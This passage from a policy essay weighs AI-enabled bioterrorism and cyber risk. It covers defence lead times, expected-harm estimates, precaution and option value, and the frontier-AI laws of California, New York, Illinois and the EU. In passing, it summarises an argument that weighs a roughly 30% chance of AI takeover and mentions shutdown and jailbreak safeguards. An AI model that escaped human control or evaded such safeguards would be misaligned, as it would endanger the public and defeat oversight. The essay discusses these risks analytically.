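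Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could guard the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to inspect anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She therefore thinks permanent restriction would be invasive and ineffective. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and urged governments to reduce the harm from whatever spreads.

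In a paper that Toner criticises, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose keeping dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and improving safeguards. Toner also supports limited restrictions that delay the spread of a capability, because they lengthen the buffer, but she rejects them as a permanent solution. However, if an attack would kill millions and no defence were in sight, a buffer would only postpone the attack, and the case for keeping restrictions would be much stronger.

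Better forecasting also lengthens the buffer by letting defenders start earlier. If researchers predicted a capability a year before the first model had it, and open-weight models matched it six months after that, defenders would have 18 months instead of six. Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of doing so. Active Site's trial later found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models, but this does not necessarily mean the warning was wrong, since a useful warning has to come before the danger.

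### What can be ready in time?

Open-weight models are about half a year behind closed ones, and few of the defences could go from plan to full operation in that time. The times below are rough judgements where no official date exists.

| Defence | When it could be ready | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to modern software | Days to months | Stolen passwords, systems that nobody updates |
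| Offline backups and recovery plans | Months | Theft of data, damage to equipment |
| Larger stocks of existing masks and gowns | Months, if factories have capacity | Poisoned food, explosives |
| Compulsory DNA screening | A year or more, mostly for legislation | Natural pathogens, plant toxins, chemicals |
| National metagenomic surveillance | Several years | Attacks that are over before anyone takes a sample |
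| A new vaccine | 100 days as a target, with factories already built | Toxins, chemicals, the first wave of infections |
| Replacement of old hospital and industrial equipment | Years | Flaws in the new equipment |

Even expanding an existing service can take longer than planners hope. The British government planned to expand its hospital metagenomics project from ten sites to as many as 30, and had 18 active a year later. New buildings take much longer. In June 2025 the government announced £1 billion for a National Biosecurity Centre in Surrey, which should begin operating in 2033–34, according to Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng*. If the present lag persists, open-weight models will have caught up with today's frontier long before then.

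Toner acknowledges that the buffer may prove too short and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is pessimistic about how society would fare if several threats arrived at once. Defenders have more time against lone attackers, who may have to wait until a similar ability fits on a laptop, which Toner says often takes a couple of years.

The buffer is most useful for work that is nearly ready, such as repairing software, buying equipment or passing a screening law that legislators have already drafted. Work on vaccine factories, surveillance networks and new hospital equipment has to start before anyone knows which model will make it urgent. Governments can justify much of that spending by the threat of natural pandemics and ordinary cybercrime, without settling how likely an AI-assisted attack is.

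Almost none of these defences would stop a bomb, and a vaccine or a sewage test would not have helped the passengers attacked with sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Their lives depended on how quickly rescuers recognised the sarin and hospitals found the antidote. The older controls on explosives and toxic chemicals matter more against such attacks, as do emergency services that have practised for them.

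## How should a rare but very large harm be weighed?

Sewage monitoring and software repairs would be useful even if nobody ever used AI in an attack. Other measures, such as restricting open-weight models, burden many people to prevent something that may never happen. To judge these measures, a government has to compare a fairly certain burden with an uncertain catastrophe. The usual starting point is expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do.

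### From a forecast to expected deaths

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

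At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, a 0.3% annual risk means 300 expected deaths a year and a 1.5% risk means 1,500, an increase of 1,200. This increase is a minimum, because every epidemic in the forecast kills more than 100,000 people. It is also an average across years, since nobody would die in nearly every year and more than 100,000 people would die in a rare one.

The experts also considered safeguards in a different scenario, where AI enables half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median risk in that scenario was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if the most capable models were closed, their developers had measures against jailbreaking, and major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points would mean at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. No single country could achieve it alone, because foreign developers publish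 many of the leading open-weight models.

The 1.5% figure needs some caution. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, although most of the experts had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their forecast implies that the risk is now about 1.5%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed 77 forecasters for Active Site's laboratory trial, their median forecast was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results. The comparison is rough because the second panel had different members and its question also covered epidemics that cost a trillion dollars. The second survey explicitly included laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and the first seems to have done so too, so the risk from misuse alone is lower.

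### How far the answer can move

Expected harm depends as much on the size of the epidemic as on its probability. The table shows the additional expected deaths per year for three increases in risk and three average death tolls.

| Rise in yearly risk | 100,000 deaths | 2.5 million deaths | 20 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 10 | 250 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 100 | 2,500 | 20,000 |
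| 1.2 percentage points | 1,200 | 30,000 | 240,000 |

The last column is roughly the toll of COVID-19. The middle column comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which models epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. Righetti estimated how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus without being stopped, and how many would try. He then estimated the chance that a release would kill more than 10,000 people, and the average death toll if it did.

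In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and helps them plan an attack. Active Site's trial found no such effect for mid-2025 models, though its uncertainty interval was wide. Righetti estimates that in this scenario the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life.

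Righetti's estimate of 14,000, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000, is the median of his simulations. Expected harm is the mean, which a few very bad simulations can pull far above the median. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for quantities with a long upper tail, the mean is nearly 60,000. A government that used only the median would leave out much of the harm it wanted to prevent.

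The worst cases also account for most of the average death toll. Righetti compared several estimates of epidemic severity, and most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. When epidemics that kill more than 100 million people were excluded, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Forecasters, especially subject experts, thought a human-caused epidemic of that size was much less likely than the historical record of natural ones suggests. If they are right, estimates based on natural epidemics are too high.

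The number of people willing to attack is even harder to estimate. Public records show about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin. In his model, raising graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to attack to one in a million alone leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both pushes expected deaths above 100,000. An AI model could raise both by itself if people became more willing to attack because they expected to succeed.

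### An estimate for open-weight models

In June 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used expected harm to judge open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he estimates that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody publishes them and closed models have good safeguards.

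Greenblatt assumes that open release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by "somewhat more than 0.1%", and that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of his total of 100,000. Pandemics the size of COVID-19 would account for the whole total only if the increase were about 0.33 percentage points. He attributes much of the risk to unusually deadly pandemics and to the possibility that one attack would inspire others, but he does not show how much each adds.

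He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for wider economic damage, so the yearly cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. Yet he concludes that publishing the weights would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use the models to study how to keep AI under human control, and the public would become more aware of the dangers. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity.

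A fifth of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people. On Greenblatt's figures, a year of open release would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000. If the risk were a hundred times smaller, release would have to reduce it by one part in 160. The conclusion depends on the risk of takeover and the effect of open weights on it, and nobody can measure either well. One reader replied that safety researchers hardly use the largest open models, which would make the benefit smaller.

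Greenblatt does not campaign for release, which he says would mean accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models. His estimate shows that a very large harm can appear on either side of the calculation. Someone who worries only about bioterrorism could use his figure of 100,000 deaths to argue for a ban, while he uses it to argue against campaigning for one.

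### Rules for deciding

**Ordinary cost-benefit analysis** compares the value of preventing deaths with the cost of preventing them. As an invented example, suppose the safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario cost $20 billion a year, including the lost benefits of restricted models. They reduce the yearly risk of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people and each life is valued at $8.75 million, that reduction is worth $7.4 billion a year, which is less than the safeguards cost. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people, the reduction is worth $186 billion a year, which is far more than they cost. The benefit equals the cost when the average epidemic kills about 270,000 people.

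In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down when the probability of a disaster shrinks slowly as its size grows. Suppose an epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, and the chance of it reaching a given death toll halves each time that toll doubles. Each doubling then adds about 69,000 deaths to the average toll. If the only limit is the world's population, the average is about 1.1 million deaths. Half of that comes from epidemics that kill more than 29 million people, although only about one epidemic in 290 is that large.

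Without an upper limit, the average in this example would be infinite. Weitzman showed that the value of avoiding a disaster can also grow without limit, because people would give up almost anything to escape near-total ruin. He argued that the result can depend mostly on assumptions about outcomes nobody has observed, so a precise estimate based on typical losses is misleading. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has. The economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's result holds only under restrictive assumptions about probabilities and people's aversion to risk. For the $20 billion policy, Weitzman's argument is a reason to study the worst epidemics before relying on an average.

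**Sunstein's precautionary principle** allows regulators to take special measures against a catastrophic risk even if they can't reliably estimate its probability, but they must consider what the measures cost and what new risks they create. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends this principle in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He rejects the broader principle that society should prevent anything that might be seriously harmful, because prevention can also be seriously harmful.

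In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein discusses a stricter rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks it can make sense when probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it does not cost too much. The $20 billion policy might qualify, since the world could afford it. Maximin is much less helpful for Greenblatt's question, because he thinks either choice could lead to catastrophe.

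**Option value** is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible choice should face a higher standard than a reversible one if new information is likely to arrive. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall them, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out.

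Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of being safe to publish, with a benefit of $10 billion, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, with a net loss of $40 billion. Publishing it this year instead of next adds $2 billion. The expected value of publishing now is

2 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 40) = $7 billion.

That is positive, so publishing now passes a simple cost-benefit test. But if a year of testing would reveal whether the model was dangerous, the developer could wait and publish only if it was safe. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × $10 billion = $9 billion, which is more than publishing now. If the tests would reveal nothing, publishing a year later would be worth only $5 billion, and the developer should publish now.

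Waiting is most valuable when good tests are coming soon. Active Site's eight-week trial left a wide range of effects possible, so a short delay may not resolve much of the uncertainty. Waiting also loses most of its value if a competitor publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. Delay has irreversible effects too, because some patients die before a treatment is ready.

### Do the probabilities mean anything?

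All these calculations except maximin need probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished with a new preface in 2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of AI's chance of causing human extinction are too unreliable for policy. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to base an estimate on, as insurers do with car accidents. There is also no theory of AI and society comparable to the physics astronomers use to estimate the risk of an asteroid impact. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, though stating them as numbers can make them look like measurements.

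Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation that reasonable people can accept, especially if the policy is expensive and some groups bear most of the cost. They give restrictions on open models as an example. Telling a small company that an expert put the risk at 10% does not explain why it must give up a useful model.

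Surveys of experts support these doubts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's second survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports forecasts of the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic will kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. The median expert on biological risk gave just over 10%, a higher forecast than about nine in ten superforecasters gave.

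In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 types of risk. The experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical measures to reduce the risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave all 24 risks more than 5% each. If the risks were independent, even 5% each would mean a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but such uniformly high estimates suggest that the experts were partly expressing concern. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

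The objection is weaker for biological misuse than for extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to extinction. They think quantitative forecasts are generally good, and Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel on AI. For an engineered epidemic, researchers can count the people with relevant training, test how many succeed in a laboratory, and use natural epidemics as a guide to severity. They still have to guess how many people would attack, but they can separate that guess from the parts of the estimate that rest on evidence.

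Some of these forecasts can be checked. Every group of forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed in Active Site's laboratory trial, but the superforecasters' median of 16% for novices with AI was much closer than the virologists' 40%. The 15 forecasters who did best also gave a lower median risk of a large outbreak than the whole panel, 0.18% compared with 0.3%. But experts expected AI to succeed on the virology test, which uses written questions, later than it did. Because experts have erred in both directions, no simple correction makes their forecasts reliable.

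Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that forecasters normally prove themselves by setting a deadline and waiting, which is unsatisfactory if they predict that everyone will die. He describes a partial remedy, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of different sizes, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens. But a good record on small disasters is only modest evidence that forecasts of very large ones are reliable, because very large disasters may have different causes.

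Another way to use uncertain probabilities is to calculate how large they must be to change the decision. If the harm would kill 2.5 million people on average, the hypothetical $20 billion policy is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly risk by more than 0.09 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,100. This method narrows the disagreement because people don't have to agree on an exact probability, but they may still disagree about the policy. Someone who believes the total risk is 0.005% will reject it, while someone who believes the risk is 1% may accept it.

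A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal also criticises the focus on extinction, but calls misuse by governments, criminals and other groups a real risk. It recommends examining the actual paths to a catastrophe and the mathematics behind claims about it. It cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although hundreds of millions of people or more could still die. The essay argues that new risks, when examined, usually resemble old ones and call for less sweeping measures than alarmed people suppose. This claim is plausible for bombings and extortion, but less certain for an epidemic from an engineered virus, since no attacker has caused one.

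### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

A more basic objection is that weighing harms by their expected size can justify absurd decisions. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2009 dialogue based on an idea by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal does not believe him, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until even a tiny chance of it is worth more than the wallet. Because Pascal decides by expected value, he has to hand the wallet over.

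Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that once extinction enters the debate about AI, almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems tolerable. It recommends the approach of the Manhattan Project's physicists, who in 1942 considered whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, and the first test went ahead three years later. This is a good example of taking an extreme possibility seriously without letting it override everything else. However, the approach is harder to apply to AI misuse, because nobody can calculate a terrorist's intentions the way the physicists calculated the atmosphere's behavior.

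Risks of 0.2% or 1.5% a year are far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Most American homeowners buy fire insurance, though the yearly chance of a home fire is only a few tenths of a percent. Pascal's mugging also depends on an unlimited reward, whereas an attack can kill at most everyone alive, which limits how much spending the risk can justify. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to about eight expected deaths a year. At $8.75 million per life, removing that risk would be worth about $70 million a year.

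The limit disappears if the calculation includes everyone who might live in the future, as some philosophers think it should. Expected harm then becomes so sensitive to tiny chances of extinction that the mugger's trick works again, and no generally accepted rule prevents it. The argument for taking misuse seriously does not depend on counting future people, because a pandemic like COVID-19 would be harmful enough to justify concern.

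### The victims of precaution

Deaths caused by a precaution count as much as deaths caused by an attack, even though the victims are harder to identify. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity became more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the higher prices led people to use less heating in cold weather, and that this killed more people than the accident itself.

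Restrictions on AI could do similar harm by slowing medical research, as the overcautious filters on biology questions might have done. Suppose the $20 billion safeguards delayed treatments, causing 5,000 deaths a year. They would do more harm than good if they prevented only 850 deaths a year, but would still save lives overall if they prevented 21,250, the figure if an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average.

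Restrictions can also weaken defenders, an argument that Astral Codex Ten sums up as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". A restriction's expected benefit is the size of the harm multiplied by how much the restriction lowers its probability. If attackers can get an equivalent model anyway, that benefit is close to zero, however terrible the attack would be. Advocates of precaution sometimes multiply by the total probability of the catastrophe instead.

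It is best to count the people who could be harmed by misuse of AI as carefully as those who could suffer without the treatments it might help find. This does not settle every case, since nobody knows how many treatments a future model would help find. But it favours measures that inconvenience few people, such as screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, over measures that take a useful tool from everyone.

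### Pricing disasters that have never happened

A risk calculation can include only the disasters someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They warn against the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to judge future dangers only by past experience. For example, cyberattacks up to 2016 would have been a poor guide to the damage NotPetya did in 2017.

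One proposal is a repeated process involving three groups. The first writes detailed scenarios that explain what causes a disaster and what might limit it. Insurance underwriters, who price risks for insurers, then estimate the probability and losses of each scenario. Decision-makers combine the results into a range of possible losses.

To prepare for terrorism losses, the US government has asked insurers to imagine a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical bills. No such attack has occurred, but the place and the area affected are specific enough for an insurer to check which customers it has there.

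Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

Here N(t) is the number of disasters in that period and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected yearly loss is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss. A disaster expected once in 200 years with a loss of $40 billion would cost $200 million a year on average. Because the model treats the losses as a distribution, it can also show how likely a much worse year is, which the average alone can't show.

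The mathematical analysis supports studying several kinds of risk at once and keeping the writers and underwriters independent, so that the people who invent a frightening story do not also decide how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues think the process would reveal neglected dangers and reduce excessive fear, since an underwriter might find that a vivid scenario requires several unlikely events in a row.

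Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail can only make it less likely. Independent underwriters can make the same mistake, though they may be less attached to a particular scenario. They also have no data on insurance claims from AI-assisted epidemics, so their estimates would at first be expert judgements, with many of the weaknesses Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

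Estimating risk scenario by scenario would be more useful for comparing policies than for finding the probability of a catastrophe. If a scenario depends on one supplier or one unrepaired system, a government can see what it would cost to remove that weakness and how much of the loss this would prevent. But the total across scenarios would still omit any that nobody had imagined. A realistic account of how to cause a disaster could also help an attacker, so the most detailed scenarios would have to stay secret, which would make the estimates harder for outsiders to check.

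## How far should regulators go?

Regulators can do anything from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans to banning anyone from training a powerful model without permission. Most measures bind developers, who are easy to find, and affect attackers only by changing which models they can get. The table lists the measures roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Main costs | Effect on an attacker outside the jurisdiction |
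|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Developers | Staff time, some loss of secrecy | Almost none directly, though governments may learn of a danger sooner |
| Required testing and audits | Developers and their auditors | Scarce specialists, later releases | None unless a bad result leads to better safeguards |
| Required safeguards and security | Developers that host models or hold weights | Blocked legitimate requests, security spending | Makes those developers' models harder to misuse or steal |
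| Liability | Companies with assets a court can seize | Insurance, lawsuits, overcautious products | Depends on the safeguards that companies adopt to avoid lawsuits |
| Limits on releasing weights | Developers and download websites | Lost research, competition and private use | A delay until someone else publishes an equivalent model |
| Licensing | Anyone who trains a large model | Slow approvals, an advantage for big firms | A longer delay, if unlicensed developers cannot catch up |
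| International agreement | Governments, and through them their developers | Concessions to rivals, inspections | Could restrict foreign developers' models too |

The laws in force at the end of 2026 mostly belong in the first two rows, although the EU also requires some safeguards and security.

### Disclosure and incident reports

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds many of the same duties in the EU AI Act, which covers more models and more kinds of harm.

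| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in California | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code of practice) |
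| Outside checks | Developer reports whether it used any | Developer reports whether it used any | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions (code of practice) |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The main duties in the state laws fall on companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million the year before. The text from the New York State Senate requires these companies to publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect unreleased weights. They must follow the framework, review it every year and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models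 they use internally, normally every three months. California imposes much the same duties, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

None of this sets a minimum level of safety. A company could comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it. It could also weaken the framework later, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's legislature noted that the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mainly makes existing commitments legally binding.

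Supporters see disclosure as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What Is California’s AI Safety Law?* describes a hope that disclosure will inform later policy.

Incident reports could supply some of that information, but New York defines a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a frontier model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A plot that the developer noticed and blocked would not count either. A government trying to prevent an attack would want to know about blocked plots, and about thefts before anyone is hurt.

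New York's fines are small for the largest companies. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (0.002% of revenue) in New York and $1.5 billion (3%) in the EU.

The state laws also apply to developers outside the United States. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which means practically every major frontier developer in the world. But a state would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no staff or money in the United States.

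The computing threshold leaves another gap. CSIS cites Epoch AI estimates that, as of May 2026, only three models were above 10^26 operations and about 15 were between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers may be higher because developers often keep their computing use secret. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" from 10^25 operations, and its AI Office can also apply that label to smaller models. The EU's approach is better suited to preventing misuse, because matching a given ability takes less computing over time and attackers may come to use models below any fixed threshold.

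### Testing and audits

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. It also says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that auditors can see unredacted documents and must judge whether the company substantially complied.

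Such an audit would expose a company that claimed to run tests but did not. It would be much less likely to show that the tests were too weak, because the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework and the law. Requiring the tests themselves is harder. New York's bill originally required outside evaluation, but the legislature removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California added a similar requirement in July 2025 and dropped it from the final bill.

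The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate models that pose a systemic risk but lets them do it themselves. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign it accept outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

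The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 order lets companies give the government access to models before release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with five developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Courts cannot enforce the accord, so a company that withdrew would face few consequences beyond embarrassment.

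Earlier promises of this kind had mixed results. Twenty companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. CSIS reports that a project tracking their performance gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. A separate 2025 review found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for abilities relevant to biological or cyber terrorism. These findings are a good argument for making at least the tests compulsory.

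Congress may replace or strengthen the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its authors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author. As of early December, no federal law had overridden the state rules.

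### Required safeguards, security and liability

A required safeguard changes how a hosted model responds to attackers in any country. The EU AI Act already obliges companies to reduce systemic risks and secure their models, without prescribing particular safeguards. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to do so and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are a serious threat to a company with European customers, but a withdrawal order cannot delete weights that people have already downloaded.

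California came close to stricter rules in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down completely. Companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have had to check their customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could "give the public a false sense of security." SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to very large models, but its requirements are weaker.

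Liability would let companies choose their own safeguards and make them pay if they chose badly. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that state lawmakers have moved away from this approach. New York's law gives victims no right to sue over violations, although it leaves their rights under other laws intact. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A victim of a terrorist attack would still have to persuade a court that a model was defective because the terrorist could misuse it.

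The threat of a lawsuit also weakens as the harm grows. At the US government's figure of $8.75 million per life, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost almost $22 trillion, far more than any company could pay. A much smaller disaster would also bankrupt the developer, so it would have little extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance would help because insurers would have their own reason to inspect safeguards, but they would have to limit their coverage.

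Liability would have even less effect on a foreign developer that publishes its weights for free and has no assets where the victims live. It might affect domestic websites that distribute the developer's models, if the law made those websites responsible. Such a rule would be much broader, because the websites would have to judge models they did not make.

### Limits on weights and licensing

None of these laws bans publishing weights outright. New York's duties apply whenever a company lets others use, copy or modify a model, so they cover open-weight releases. The EU exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. Özcan and colleagues propose going further with a tiered system, in which developers would have to meet stricter conditions as models became more capable. In their article for Transformer, they suggest only verified users might get the weights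 of some future models.

A country that applied this system alone could not control what other countries published. In 2025, OpenAI tested gpt-oss for misuse before releasing it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without comparable evaluations. Licence terms also offer weak protection. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

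Under a licensing system, a developer would need official approval before it trained or released a powerful model. OpenAI publicly supported the idea in 2023. New York requires large developers to file a statement before they operate in the state, but the statement is not a licence and mostly gives owners' names and contact details. An agency that granted licences would have to judge whether each model was safe, and its staff would need skills for which AI companies pay very high salaries.

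China comes somewhat closer to licensing. Since 2023 it has required some public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that its rules on generative AI focused on areas like content control and intellectual property, and paid less attention to risks specific to advanced models. China's government clearly can control what its companies release, but preventing catastrophic misuse has not been a main reason for doing so.

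A more limited alternative to licensing would let developers release models by default but give the government power to stop a particularly dangerous one. Leadership Now Project, an American business group, proposed such a power in November 2026. It would burden ordinary developers much less than licensing, but for an open-weight model it would be useful only if the government had time to test the model before release.

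### Do rules bind only the law-abiding?

Many laws hinder criminals by binding the businesses they depend on. Banks have to check their customers, for example, even though money launderers have no intention of obeying financial law. Critics of regulation argue that terrorists and hostile states will ignore any law, so the burden falls on people who were never going to attack anyone. This is true of a rule that only forbids misuse of AI, but a rule that binds the businesses attackers depend on could still hinder them.

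The attackers in the known cases depended on companies that governments can regulate. The Yemeni group was far outside American control, but it wrote its missile software with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, an American company. Former Boko Haram members named six AI products, five of them American. A law requiring the makers of those five products to detect misuse better could have affected an insurgency in Nigeria without the Nigerian government's help.

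Still, people can switch to another model when one company's model refuses, as the operator of the platform behind the chikungunya research did. Rules that bind only one company may therefore just move attackers to other models, unless those models are noticeably worse.

The reply to the critics fails completely when an attacker can get an equally useful model that no regulated company controls. This can happen if a foreign developer publishes one, a spy steals one and passes it on, or a regulated company has already released the weights. The reply also fails when the attacker is a state that can train its own model, or when older models are good enough for the attack. In all these situations, further rules for frontier developers impose burdens without helping to stop the attack.

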